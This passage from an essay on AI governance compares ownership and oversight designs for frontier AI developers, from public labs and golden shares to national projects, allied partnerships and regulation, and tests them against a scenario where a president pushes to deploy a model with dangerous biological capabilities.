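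Allies could complain or leave. The threat to leave would be serious at the start, because the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan makes most of the chips, but it would be weak once the chips were running in an American data centre. Belfield himself recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project and were then shut out after the war. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American protection, so they would think hard before leaving.

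One of his technical ideas could give the allies real power. Engineers could build chips that start a large training run only after several parties have each approved it with a cryptographic signature. If three governments held the keys, each could veto a run, and Washington could not override the veto. The keys would affect a model's release only if they were also required to run the finished model.

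Belfield suggests an International AI Agency for audits, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would both promote access to AI and check compliance with safety rules. The same dual mandate made the Atomic Energy Commission a poor regulator, so the allies would do better to create a separate body for each task.

### Regulation without a change of owner

Belfield's paper also describes how a government could strictly regulate private developers. A company would need permission for each large training run, and would have to protect its models from theft and report how it used its data centres. Independent testers would examine each finished model, and a regulator could block its release. He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of the cost of development.

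In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes tougher rules to prevent anyone from building AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. He would put hard caps on the computing power used to train or run a model, enforced partly through the chips' hardware. Developers of the most dangerous systems would also face strict liability, which means they would pay for any harm even if they were not careless.

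Liability is a better check on private owners than on public ones, as the failed lawsuits over the Nevada bomb tests suggest. But no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage, an expected cost to society of $20 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected cost is $5 billion, and it will want to go ahead if the release earns $10 billion. Even with liability, the government would need the power to forbid the release.

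| Design | Who owns it | Who appoints the leaders | Who can stop a release | Who audits | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New public laboratory | Universities or other public bodies | A board chosen by the government | The laboratory | Anyone, if it publishes its methods | Millions for a small model, billions near the frontier |
| Converted companies | The federal government, with local owners for the computers | The president | The agency's head or the president | Congress | Low price, then continuing losses |
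| Golden share | Private shareholders | Mostly the shareholders | The company, or the state if the share covers releases | Nobody new, unless the terms allow inspection | Almost nothing |
| National project | The government, or companies under its orders | The president, with Senate approval for the board | The board or the president | A special inspector general | Up to trillions, plus computing |
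| Allied partnership | Governments and companies together | Mainly the US government | The US government | Perhaps an international agency | Hundreds of billions, shared |
| Regulation only | Private shareholders | The shareholders | The company or the regulator | Independent testers | The regulator's budget |

Regulation has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. Norway's safety regulator had strong powers but hardly used them, and the president can now dismiss the heads of an American licensing agency. An agency would also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. A modest public laboratory could train some of them, so regulation and a public laboratory would work well together.

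### A dangerous model and an impatient president

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and testers find that it can guide a novice through every step of making a deadly virus. Nobody has found a reliable way to block this. A rival country has just announced a stronger model, and the president wants thousands of soldiers and officials to have the developer's model within a week.

| Design | Who could say no | What the president could do about it |
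|---|---|---|
| New public laboratory | Its director and supervisory board | Threaten its funding, or use a private company's model |
| Converted companies | The agency's head, and the computers' owners if the law lets them | Dismiss the head |
| Golden share | The company's board | Withhold consent for something else the company needs |
| National project | The safety board | Dismiss the objectors, or call the deployment strategic |
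| Allied partnership | Allies, but only for use in their own countries, unless they hold keys to the chips | Go ahead in the United States |
| Regulation only | The company and the regulator, separately | Replace the regulator's heads, then put pressure on the company |

The national project has the most elaborate safeguards, but several of them would not help here. Its employees can halt a training run, but this model has already finished training. They could still object through the dissent procedure, which would probably take longer than a week. The inspector general could write a damning report, but most of it would be classified. So the decision would depend on a few board members and on how well Congress had written the voting rule.

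Under regulation, both the regulator and the company could refuse the president. He could dismiss the regulator's heads, but he would still have to overcome the company's refusal. He could threaten to cancel its contracts or invoke the Defense Production Act, but the company could go to court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, and the public would learn of the dispute. Under a golden share, the company could resist in the same way, but it would be refusing alone because the president himself would hold the veto.

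All this assumes that the company wants to refuse. If losing customers to a competitor made its managers as eager as the president to deploy, the regulator would be the only obstacle under private ownership, and a golden share in the president's hands would be useless. Congress could make the regulator's refusal harder to override by requiring the testers to send their results to both parties' leaders in Congress before any deployment, and by letting a court suspend the release while it examined the evidence. Both steps are possible without state ownership and would be just as necessary with it.
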